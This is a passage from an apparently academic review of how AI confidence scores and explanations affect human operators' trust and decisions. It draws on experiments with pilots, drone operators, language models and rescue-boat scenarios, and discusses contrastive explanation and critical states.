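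The AI Act leaves most requirements for aircraft and many drones to aviation law instead of applying Articles 13 and 14 directly. The Omnibus also amends the EU's civil aviation regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning in aviation defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system reaches its results, with suitable detail and timing. The guidance also calls for monitoring the confidence of the system's output and checking that the system is still operating in the conditions it was designed for. A confidence score could meet part of these requirements, but a drone's operator would still need an account of how the system reached its result and a warning when the drone had left the conditions in which the score was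 tested.

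## What operators understand and do

An accurate confidence score can still mean nothing to the operator. Suppose the rescue boat's screen shows "87%" beside a proposed route. The score is meaningful to the operator if it passes three tests. It passes the *event test* if the operator can say what event it refers to, such as the boat reaching the casualties. It passes the *rate test* if they can predict roughly how often the agent fails at that score, and the *action test* if the score gives them reason to act differently. All three tests depend on the operator as well as the score, so a display that passes with a trained operator can fail with a newcomer.

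### "87%", "somewhat confident" and a coloured bar

Without a caption, "87%" fails the event test because the operator can't tell whether it means the policy's preference for the route or the chance that the trip succeeds. The caption "chance of reaching the casualties" would fix that. For the rate test, it would also suggest that 13 in 100 trips fail, which is correct if the score is calibrated for the present conditions. The action test depends on the stakes, which set the threshold for accepting a route, and on the agent's other scores. If the threshold is 75%, the operator would accept a route scored at either 87% or 95%, so the display is useful only if some routes score below 75%.

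Tatasciore and colleagues used words at their simulated control station because the label "somewhat confident" takes less effort to read than a number. But the phrase doesn't indicate 60% rather than 50% or 80%, so operators can't tell from it how often the advice is correct until someone explains it, as the training did for the students in the study. Even then, the label alone gave the students no reason to refuse the advice.

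A coloured bar adds a code that the operator has to learn. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) used a bar to show the chance that a radar image contained an enemy target. The bar was red and filled three quarters of its frame for 75%, orange and half-length for 50%, and yellow and short for 25%. Red therefore meant a confident detection, but an operator used to seeing faults marked in red could take it as a warning about the aid. The yellow bar is also misleading because it seems to show low confidence. A 25% chance of a target is a 75% chance of no target, so the yellow bar carries as much information as the red one.

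The bars also had the percentage printed on them. The 41 students in the experiment saw each image for one second, read the aid's message and decided whether a target was present. With clear images, they reported a target on 77% of trials when the score was 75%, on 52% when it was 50% and on 34% when it was 25%. Their answers followed the scores closely, and the scores matched how often targets were present in those trials.

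The students seem to have understood the score well but used it poorly. Someone who ignored the images and always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time. The students also had the images, yet judging by the reported averages, they were right only about 70% of the time at either score. Spain and Bliss were concerned about false alarms, which rose from 26% of target-free images at the lowest score to 63% at the highest. But if missing a target is as bad as a false alarm, the students should have answered "target" even more often at 75%.

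The aid's reputation also affected how students interpreted the same score. Half had read that the aid was highly advanced, and half that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the score was 75%, the first group reported a target on 85% of trials and the second on 74%, although the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

### Learning what a percentage means

People can learn the true success rate behind a score if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with a confidence score. The participants judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

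The researchers modelled how each person translated the score into a chance of being right:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the displayed score, v is the chance that the person attaches to it, b is their general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. At the start, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, a person reads 87% as 87%, but 50% as 65%, 30% as 50% and 10% as 29%. An average newcomer would therefore read a high score about right and miss much of the warning in a low one, though individuals varied widely.

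Each person then had 50 trials with one of four scales. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Scale | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low scores mark right answers) | 42% | 69% |

Based on the study's distributions, an answer scored 60% was right about 96% of the time on the standard scale but only about 1% of the time on the overconfident one. By the end, people did equally well on both, so they had learned what the scores meant instead of taking them literally. The reversed scale was much harder, with 44% of people failing to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% on the others.

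An operator can therefore pass the rate test with a score that is numerically wrong, as long as higher scores still mean better odds. But the experiment made this unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time, and half of the answers were wrong, which gave people many failures to learn from. An operator who refuses a route usually doesn't find out whether it would have worked, and sees few failures if the agent fails only once in 20 trips.

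What operators have learned about a system's confidence scores can also go out of date. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, review evidence that people's trust lags behind changes in a system's reliability and reacts more strongly to failures than to successes. A crew that learned over a calm summer that "70%" is nearly always fine may still believe it during the autumn storms, even if it is no longer true.

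### Sure, somewhat sure and not sure

Language models often give people an answer in fluent prose with no confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of a model's accuracy, based on such answers, with the model's internal confidence, computed from token probabilities. The *calibration gap* is how much further people's estimates are from the true success rates than the internal confidence is. The *discrimination gap* is how much less reliably people's estimates distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones than the internal confidence does.

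In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with about 0.60 for people's estimates, which is not far above guessing. On the exam questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities were useful for identifying likely errors, but people did not get this information from the explanations.

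A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates rose with the certainty expressed. Estimates also rose with length, from bare answers that gave no reasons to short explanations to long ones. With GPT-3.5, the bare answers had about nine words, while the short and long explanations had medians of 34 and 115. Length was unrelated to accuracy, and long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for bare answers).

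Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed there, so three plain phrases were enough to give people a better idea of when the model was likely to be wrong.

That knowledge did not make people's own exam answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they replaced it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful fails the action test if the reader has no better answer. These models are now old and the gaps may have changed size, but an operator who doesn't know the subject would have the same difficulty with a newer model.

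Researchers have not settled whether numbers or words are the better way to express confidence. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that none of the studies it covered compared the two directly. Tatasciore and colleagues cite older research by Bisantz and colleagues in which people's judgements were about equally accurate with either.

An agent's confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when an AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small, but it makes operators a little less likely to recheck a decision when the agent is confident and wrong.

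### Thirty pilots and an icing aid

The best-known evidence for displaying confidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable this aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated graph of its confidence, which could be high, variable or low.

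Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Tatasciore and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, add that these pilots were less prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an aid instead of checking the evidence.

The graph did well on all three tests. It described the aid's competence in the current encounter, and the pilots' better estimates suggest they had a fair idea of the failure rates. It also gave them a strong reason to act differently, because the advice was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% of the time at low confidence.

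Many pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. One in four of these rejections was disuse, because the advice was right. Tatasciore and colleagues call the strategy problematic for that reason, but for a pilot who has no time to check, rejecting advice that is usually wrong is still much better than accepting it. The danger is that pilots may carry the habit over to an aid whose low-confidence advice is usually right.

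### Two labels and 200 missions

The Recommender in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues was such an aid. The experiment also tested whether confidence labels work better when people can see the aid's reasoning. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display, which showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other 100, bar graphs showed each vehicle's score on each factor, and symbols showed which conditions the scores included. If the Recommender had not taken into account rain on a vehicle's path, the graph had no rain symbol.

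One in ten of the correct recommendations came with a harmless error in the graphs, so students would sometimes be wrong to refuse just because they spotted a mistake. After every mission, they learned whether the Recommender's advice and their own choice had been right.

The table gives the average results. The columns for the two labels cover only the students who saw them.

| | No labels | Labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" | Sparse reasoning | Full reasoning |
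|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct choice | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 |

Students who saw confidence labels did no better than students who didn't, and their workload and trust were no different. They still paid attention to the labels. When advice from the Recommender was labelled "highly confident", they decided faster and were more inclined to accept it, which helped them when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Their sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the labels.

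A shift in bias is not a fault in itself, since people should lean further towards advice that is more often right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the best lean as

c = −ln(p/(1 − p)) / d′,

where p is the chance that the advice is right. For "somewhat confident" advice, this gives −0.22, and the students' average of −0.23 was almost exactly that. For "highly confident" advice it gives −1.22, much further towards acceptance than their −0.53. They knew that the label meant 90% but continued to second-guess the advice.

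Even perfect use of the labels would have improved the students' choices only slightly. Someone with a d′ of 1.9 who leaned toward the aid's advice by the best amount for each label would make about 88 good choices in 100. With an unlabelled aid that is right 75% of the time, the same person could make about 86 by always leaning toward its advice by the best single amount. An experiment with 131 students could easily miss a difference this small, so the null result is what one should expect from these labels. It does not show that people ignore or misunderstand confidence information.

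The reasoning display was more useful, raising d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 and saving about a second per decision. But nearly all the gain came from students accepting right advice more often. They refused wrong advice hardly any more often, which is odd because the display made the Recommender's errors visible. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not always study such information closely enough to check the advice.

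They had also expected the two kinds of information to work together, with the label "somewhat confident" prompting students to look for errors in the graphs. They found no sign of this, as the shift in bias between the labels was about the same with either display.

### Dots and graded alarms

More detailed confidence scores do not necessarily help people more than two labels do. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley (2017 and 2019), which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its answer with a numerical rating of the strength of its evidence, a percentage, or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

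Likelihood ratios are hard to interpret. A ratio of 39:1 in favour of blue means that the evidence is 39 times as likely to appear when blue dominates as when orange does. That means a 97.5% chance that blue dominates only if the two colours dominate equally often. But percentages didn't help either, so the difficulty of the format can't explain the null results.

Experiments have found benefits from graded alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared ordinary alarms, which show either "OK" or "too high", with graded alarms that can also show "potentially too high". People performed better with the graded alarms while also doing a second task without automated help. The intermediate stage helps someone in that position decide when an interruption is worthwhile, since they can respond at once to a strong alarm and leave a weak one until they have a moment.

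### More use without better results

Showing people an agent's confidence can lead them to use the agent more without improving what they achieve with it. In *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information* (Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, 2016), 60 people had half an hour to complete up to 30 text-editing tasks. They could correct grammatical mistakes themselves, or use transcriptions an agent had already produced, either reviewing them for errors or accepting them unread. Half saw the agent's confidence in each transcription, on five levels from very low to very high.

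People who saw the confidence score did a larger share of agent tasks. The effect was clearest where pay did not favour agent tasks. Among people on a flat fee, the number of agent tasks rose from 50 without the score to 94 with it. Among people who earned more for agent tasks than for their own, it rose only from 184 to 194. People who saw the score also accepted more transcriptions unread, but selectively. On average, 55% of the transcriptions they accepted unread had very high confidence scores and another 30% had high scores.

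None of this significantly affected the share of tasks participants got right, the money they earned or the time they took. Verame and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent the time they saved unproductively, and some said in interviews that they preferred harder tasks. They also note that a larger sample might have revealed a difference. They conclude that designers should display confidence if possible, because it makes people more likely to take up a system. Increasing uptake is a reasonable aim for a home thermostat that its owner might otherwise abandon, but a poor one for a rescue boat, where the operator should use the agent more only if it makes the rescues go better.

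The score was reliable, but 13 of the 30 people who saw it said they did not rely on it. These participants tended to distrust software they considered similar. For them, the score failed the rate test for a reason better calibration would not fix.

A display of confidence can also distract people from what they are trying to achieve. In an experiment with the video game Tetris, 51 people taught an agent to play by pressing one button for good moves and another for bad ones. Some saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty, some saw a chart of how many lines it had cleared, and the rest saw neither. People with the uncertainty chart pressed the buttons 3.9 times as often as people with no chart, but their agents cleared an average of only 645 lines per game at the end of training, compared with 927 for agents trained without a chart and 1,242 for those whose trainers saw the line count. These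 final differences were not statistically significant, although agents in the uncertainty group also did consistently worse during training.

The way the bars measured uncertainty may explain this. The agent was rated uncertain when the current arrangement of blocks was unlike any it had received feedback on, so any feedback lowered the bar, even praise for a bad move. The researchers suspect that trainers tried to lower the bar instead of teaching the agent to play well. Someone who took a low bar to mean that the agent now played well would have failed the event test.

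### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ most clearly in what a low score meant. For the pilots, the advice was probably wrong, whereas for the students with the Recommender it was less certain but still probably right. Tatasciore and colleagues give this as a reason their results differ from McGuirl and Sarter's, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. It also fits the doughnut-truck experiment, in which ratings of the truck's prospects helped people decide when cancelling was the better choice. The comparison is imperfect because the pilots were experts with a continually updated graph and the students were novices with a two-word label. A direct test would give two groups the same task and labels, but set the success rate at low confidence to 25% for one group and 60% for the other.

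Studies have also used "likelihood" for different events. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues in which people received different statistics about a threat detector. One was the hit rate, the share of threats that set off the alarm, and another was the predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 10 of 100 images contain a threat, and the alarm sounds for 9 of them and for 18 of the other 90. The hit rate is 90%, but only a third of the alarms are real, so someone who mistook the hit rate for the predictive value would trust the alarm far too much. A person who hears an alarm needs the predictive value, and Schuler found predictive values the most informative.

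A second task changes what people want from a confidence score. In Schuler's experiment, 125 people kept a moving marker on target while checking images for threats, with an aid that raised alarms. They could check an alarm against the images, but this took time from tracking. In the two groups with the best aids, whose alarms were right 57% and 67% of the time, the number of people who accepted nearly every alarm unchecked rose from 5 to 15 out of 50 over the session. The two groups responded to alarms less accurately as the session went on, but their tracking and total scores improved.

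These people gave up some accuracy on one task to gain more on the other. A confidence score could help with such a trade-off by showing which alarms are safe to accept unchecked. An experiment with a single task would miss much of that benefit. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students made correct choices 1.7 seconds faster on "highly confident" missions, but they had no other task to spend the time on. The researchers suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when other tasks compete for their attention. Participants in the graded-alarm studies had competing tasks, as did the pilots, who also had to fly an aircraft.

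*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* also notes that continually monitoring confidence cues can increase workload. It describes an earlier system that gave cues only when a person seemed to trust the machine too much or too little, which improved both trust and team performance. An operator watching six boats might do better if the score appeared only when it should change their mind.

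Experience with the agent reduces the advantage of being told about it in advance. In another of Schuler's experiments, people given likelihood information at the start adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn from results. People learn an aid's general record fairly quickly from feedback after every trial, which Tatasciore and colleagues also provided. That feedback does not show which of the next ten decisions is doubtful, so a score for each decision can still add information. But experience does not always make expectations accurate. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect perfection and react too strongly to errors.

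Recent experiments with new designs have also produced mixed results on how much people rely on confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, by contrast, people came to depend heavily on the score, but they were given nothing else to base their decisions on. People answering real questions can weigh the score against their own knowledge and the AI's reasons.

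Whether operators can act on a confidence score depends partly on their experience with the task. The instructor pilots knew how to handle an aircraft without the aid's advice, so they could rely on their own skill when the score was low. Most people who read GPT-3.5's answers to exam questions couldn't answer the questions well themselves, so even after a correct warning, they had to choose between the model's answer and a worse one of their own.

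## Whether a confidence score explains a decision

A low score can warn an operator that a route is doubtful without showing what is wrong with it. To correct the route rather than just refuse it, the operator needs to know why the agent chose it. Whether the score helps with that depends on what counts as an explanation.

### Why this route rather than that one

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of work in philosophy and the social sciences, describes explanations as answers to questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q, the *foil*, did not. People often leave the foil unstated, but a different foil calls for a different answer. In an example from Khalifa, a philosopher who defends this view, explaining why a student called Jane did well in chemistry when John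 did not is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry but not in biology.

The same is true of the boat's northern route. If the foil is the direct route, the answer may be that waves are breaking over the shoals. If the foil is waiting for daylight, the answer is that the casualties are in the water.

A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for every cause. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that the answer only has to cite the difference between the two cases. If a program labels a picture a spider and someone asks why not a beetle, the answer can cite the eight legs without mentioning the eyes, wings or stinger.

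*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds a formal model on Lipton's idea and distinguishes two kinds of question. A counterfactual question compares what happened with a hypothetical alternative, such as "Why did the boat go north rather than straight across?" A bi-factual question compares two things that both happened, such as "Why did the boat go north today but straight across yesterday?" If the answer to either question is the swell, the operator also learns that the boat would have gone straight across in a calmer sea. The paper cites an argument that such explanations let people understand and contest a decision without knowing how the system works internally, so a neural network's decisions can be explained even if the network itself is unreadable.

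### Two boats with the same scores

A score of 0.9 for the northern route contains no information about the alternatives, so an operator can't use it alone to explain why the agent chose that route over another. Scores for both routes are more useful. In the example at the start, the northern route had a 0.9 chance of success and a value of 66, and the direct route had a 0.7 chance and a value of 60. "The agent chose north because it estimated a higher value there" is a true explanation, though a short one. The operator can also work out that the agent would have preferred the direct route at any estimated chance of success above 0.76, since that route takes 10 minutes and success earns 100 points.

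The explanation gives only the estimates, so an operator who knows that the swell has just dropped cannot tell from the screen whether the 0.7 already accounts for the drop.

Two agents can make the same decisions with the same confidence for different reasons. Suppose two autonomous boats each choose between a direct route over shoals and a northern route that avoids them. The *swell boat* measures the waves over the shoals by radar and goes north when they are high. The *fleet boat* counts fishing boats. In its training data, the local crews stayed in harbour whenever the swell was high and went out on all other days, so it learned to go north when there were no fishing boats at sea. For a year, both boats take the direct route on calm days with a confidence of 0.9 and the northern route on rough days with a confidence of 0.8, and both sets of scores are calibrated. Then the crews buy larger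 vessels and start to fish in high swell. The fleet boat detects the vessels and takes the direct route into breaking waves, still displaying a confidence of 0.9.

Explaining a decision means identifying what it depended on. The two boats' actions and scores were identical, but their decisions depended on different things. The score can't show this difference, so it does not explain the decision.

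Real agents can resemble the fleet boat. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play Amidar, a video game in which the player collects points while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to hide from enemies and dodge them. But when the researchers removed one enemy, which should make the game easier, the agent played significantly worse on average, and it got worse still as they removed more. They concluded that the agent had been using the enemies merely as a signal for how to act.

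The exact match between the boats' scores is an idealisation. If the crews had misjudged the swell on one day in 200, a year's log would contain about two days on which the boats behaved differently, and an analyst who compared the logs might notice. An operator with only one boat would have no second log to compare. The argument therefore holds even if the scores match only roughly while the operator learns to rely on the score.

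A defender of the score could correctly object that both boats went north for the same reason, because each gave that route the higher value. The narrower conclusion is that scores for the alternatives explain a choice given the agent's estimates, but not the estimates themselves.

On another view, an explanation only has to give the operator a good reason to accept the route, even if it doesn't identify what the decision depended on. "Routes with this score succeed nine times in ten" is such a reason, but it differs from the agent's basis for choosing the route. If the fishing crews change their habits, that basis may no longer hold, even though the operator can still cite the score's past success rate.

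### Relying on experts without following their reasons

The better defence of confidence scores is that operators can do without explanations. Patients let surgeons operate on them without following the medical reasoning, and captains take a harbour pilot's advice in waters they don't know. They rely on the expert's track record, which may be better evidence than the expert's reasons because an outsider can't judge those reasons. A patient is better off with a surgeon who has good results, even if another with poor results explains more. A calibrated score gives the operator a similar track record, showing how often the agent has been right at each level of confidence.

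Explanations can also misrepresent how the agent made a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes *faithful* explanations, which reflect the computation behind a decision, from *plausible* ones, which people find coherent and understandable. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. If designers added a language model to the fleet boat to describe its decisions, the model might write "high swell over the shoals" every time the boat went north. The operator would find this convincing but would have as much trouble telling the two boats apart as before.

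There is some evidence that people can judge agents by their record alone. In the trivia tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI teammates that they knew only by nicknames. They weren't told how the AIs had performed in the past but could watch them play. The order in which teams drafted the AIs had a correlation of 0.76 with the points the AIs earned in the in-person tournament, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.57 in the online tournament, which could be chance with only eight AIs. Teams could also mute an AI that kept giving wrong answers, and the researchers estimate that doing so raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

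The AIs' written explanations, by contrast, often persuaded people for poor reasons. The best signs of a right answer were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in the explanation, but people tended to follow explanations that contained quotations or were worded like the question. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both whether the answer was right and whether people followed the explanation.

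This defence shows that operators can be justified in relying on an agent they do not understand, at least in familiar conditions, but it does not show that the score explains anything. The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks, because a captain knows roughly how a pilot works, can ask questions, and can expect the pilot to notice that the fishing crews have changed their habits. None of this is true of the fleet boat, whose record is as good as the swell boat's until it fails. Building a record also requires failures. Only 9% of the trivia teams' muting decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late, after the AI may already have lost the team points. Such losses are acceptable in a trivia game, but a rescue service can't accept wrecks as a way of learning when to rely on an agent.

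### Confidence against feature explanations

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence scores and explanations directly. In the study, 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more and could then keep their own answer or switch to an AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as eight times out of ten.

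People who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80%, while people who did not see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The effect was the same for participants who had to choose without seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the score did not make final answers more accurate, however. The AI was right in 75% of cases and people on their own in 65%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. On these averages, a confidence score could not improve on the best simple policy, which was to accept every AI answer.

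A second experiment replaced the confidence score with an explanation. Nine new participants saw a bar for each fact, showing how far that fact had moved the prediction towards a high or a low income. The bars came from the Shapley method, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The researchers compared these participants with 18 from the first experiment, some of whom had seen the confidence score and the rest neither the score nor an explanation. People who saw the bars switched no more often than people who saw neither, and about equally often whether the AI was confident or not. Those who saw the score switched more often than both other groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

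Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the bars. Still, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy offer a plausible explanation for the lack of a visible effect. People could have inferred the AI's confidence from the bars, because the prediction is uncertain when the bars on the two sides almost cancel out. But those without training in machine learning may not have thought to add the bars up, and may have checked only whether the longest one made sense. The longest bar was often marital status, which looked sensible whether or not the AI was confident.

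The researchers contrast this with an earlier case in which explanations exposed a serious flaw in an image classifier, which had treated snow as a sign of a husky. Like the fleet boat, the classifier relied on a coincidence in its data. The income model had no obvious flaw of this kind for the bars to reveal. An explanation may thus help show whether an agent's method is sound but be of little use for finding which decisions of a sound agent are doubtful.

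Explanations can also lead people to accept more of an AI's advice without making them more selective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises one experiment in which explanations encouraged people to accept the advice but did not improve results more than confidence scores alone did. In another, people accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the incorrect advice. The reasoning display in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues had a similar effect.

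### A reversal on logic questions

Newer language models write explanations in full sentences, and recent results with such explanations vary by task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each person answered alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the image. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed people's confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

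In a second experiment, with 100 people, separate groups received different kinds of support for the same type of puzzle. The researchers chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People without help solved 24.6%, and the groups with an AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did best, but the differences between the kinds of support could be due to chance.

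The results changed when 80 other people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right on 60% of the questions.

| Information shown | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
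| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people shown the AI's explanation scored above the 60% they could have got by accepting every answer. Those shown probabilities scored well below 60%.

The results probably reversed in part because an LSAT question contains all the evidence a reader needs to check a written argument line by line, whereas a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The type of task may not account for the whole reversal, however, because the experiments used different AI systems, and on the visual puzzles the written explanations and the probabilities came from different models.

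The LSAT result also supports showing people arguments more than it supports explaining agents' decisions. A good explanation of an LSAT answer gives reasons why the answer is right, and a reader who checks them can benefit even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Similarly, the swell over the shoals is a sound reason for any boat to go north, but only one boat's decision was based on it.

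### Explanations in place of checking

An explanation may add little to a confidence score when people can inspect the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with an AI that always showed its verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another saw which passages of the evidence had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had relied on, and each person decided whether to use its verdict or do more research.

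The certainty score affected how often people used the verdict, which was 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The explanations made no significant difference to this. People who read an explanation of the verdict used it 58% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read an explanation of the certainty and 54% for those who read neither. The explanations also didn't significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they reduced checking. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups with one.

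*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar shift in an eye-tracking study of people reviewing an AI's advice on hospital shift plans. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan they were supposed to judge, which the researchers interpreted as explanations replacing independent checking. Participants welcomed the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less advice and were no more confident in their decisions. Checking less may be reasonable if the explanation is faithful and complete. But if it came from the fleet boat's language model, an operator who checked less would not look at the waves, which is the only check that could reveal the problem.

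Pooling many experiments does not settle the question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Improvements over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

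The change fits the LSAT result, since generative AI can write out an argument for a reader to check. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in their tasks or participants.

### Explaining the doubt

Designers can combine a score with an explanation by explaining the score itself. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a test in which five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that displayed its uncertainty. Even with this score, they agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. When the researchers added an explanation of what made the model uncertain, the experts became more confident in its correct answers and less confident in the wrong answers that it had marked as uncertain. The reported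 improvement does not extend to wrong answers with low uncertainty. These are more dangerous, and explaining the uncertainty can't help much with them because there is so little to explain.

This test is too small to support strong conclusions. In the larger experiment by Warren and colleagues, explaining uncertainty showed no advantage over explaining the verdict, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

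### Critical states

Another combination uses action confidence to choose which of the agent's decisions to show people. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from the observation that nobody can review what an agent would do in every situation, and that in most situations it hardly matters. A *critical state* is one in which the policy greatly prefers a few actions to all the others. They give two definitions. In the first, a state x is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold t. In the second, it is critical if

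maxᵤ Q(x, u) − averageᵤ Q(x, u) > t,

which means that choosing an action at random would be much worse than choosing the best one.

For the boat, the policy entropy was 0.69 in open water and 0.06 in the shoals, so the shoals are clearly the more critical state. The value formula gives 2.7 in open water and 3.7 in the shoals, a smaller difference because open water also offers one bad action, turning back, which lowers the average. The display misled an operator who took 99% for a chance of success, but it is useful here for showing where the agent treats its choice as important.

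Entropy can identify critical states only if the policy's actions are more random in other states. Ordinary training may produce a policy that always favors one action in each state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds a bonus at each step in proportion to the policy's entropy. The agent then acts almost at random except in states where the choice of action matters.

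Their main experiment tested whether critical states help people judge when to take control. They trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A, which had more training, crashed on average once every 700 time steps, and policy B once every 640. These rates are nearly equal, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle, and a passenger who knew only the crash rates couldn't tell which situations those were.

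Sixty people each saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy and what the car did in them, another saw a minute of driving, and the third saw randomly chosen states. To avoid showing the first group ten nearly identical scenes, the researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded moments, sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical scene from each. Participants then looked at new scenes and rated how likely they would be to take control.

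People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from policy B than from policy A. The other two groups did not distinguish between the policies this way. The critical-states group also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but that difference was not statistically significant. The analysis of when people took control pooled seven scenes, so it is stronger evidence that they recognised the worse policy than that they knew when it would fail.

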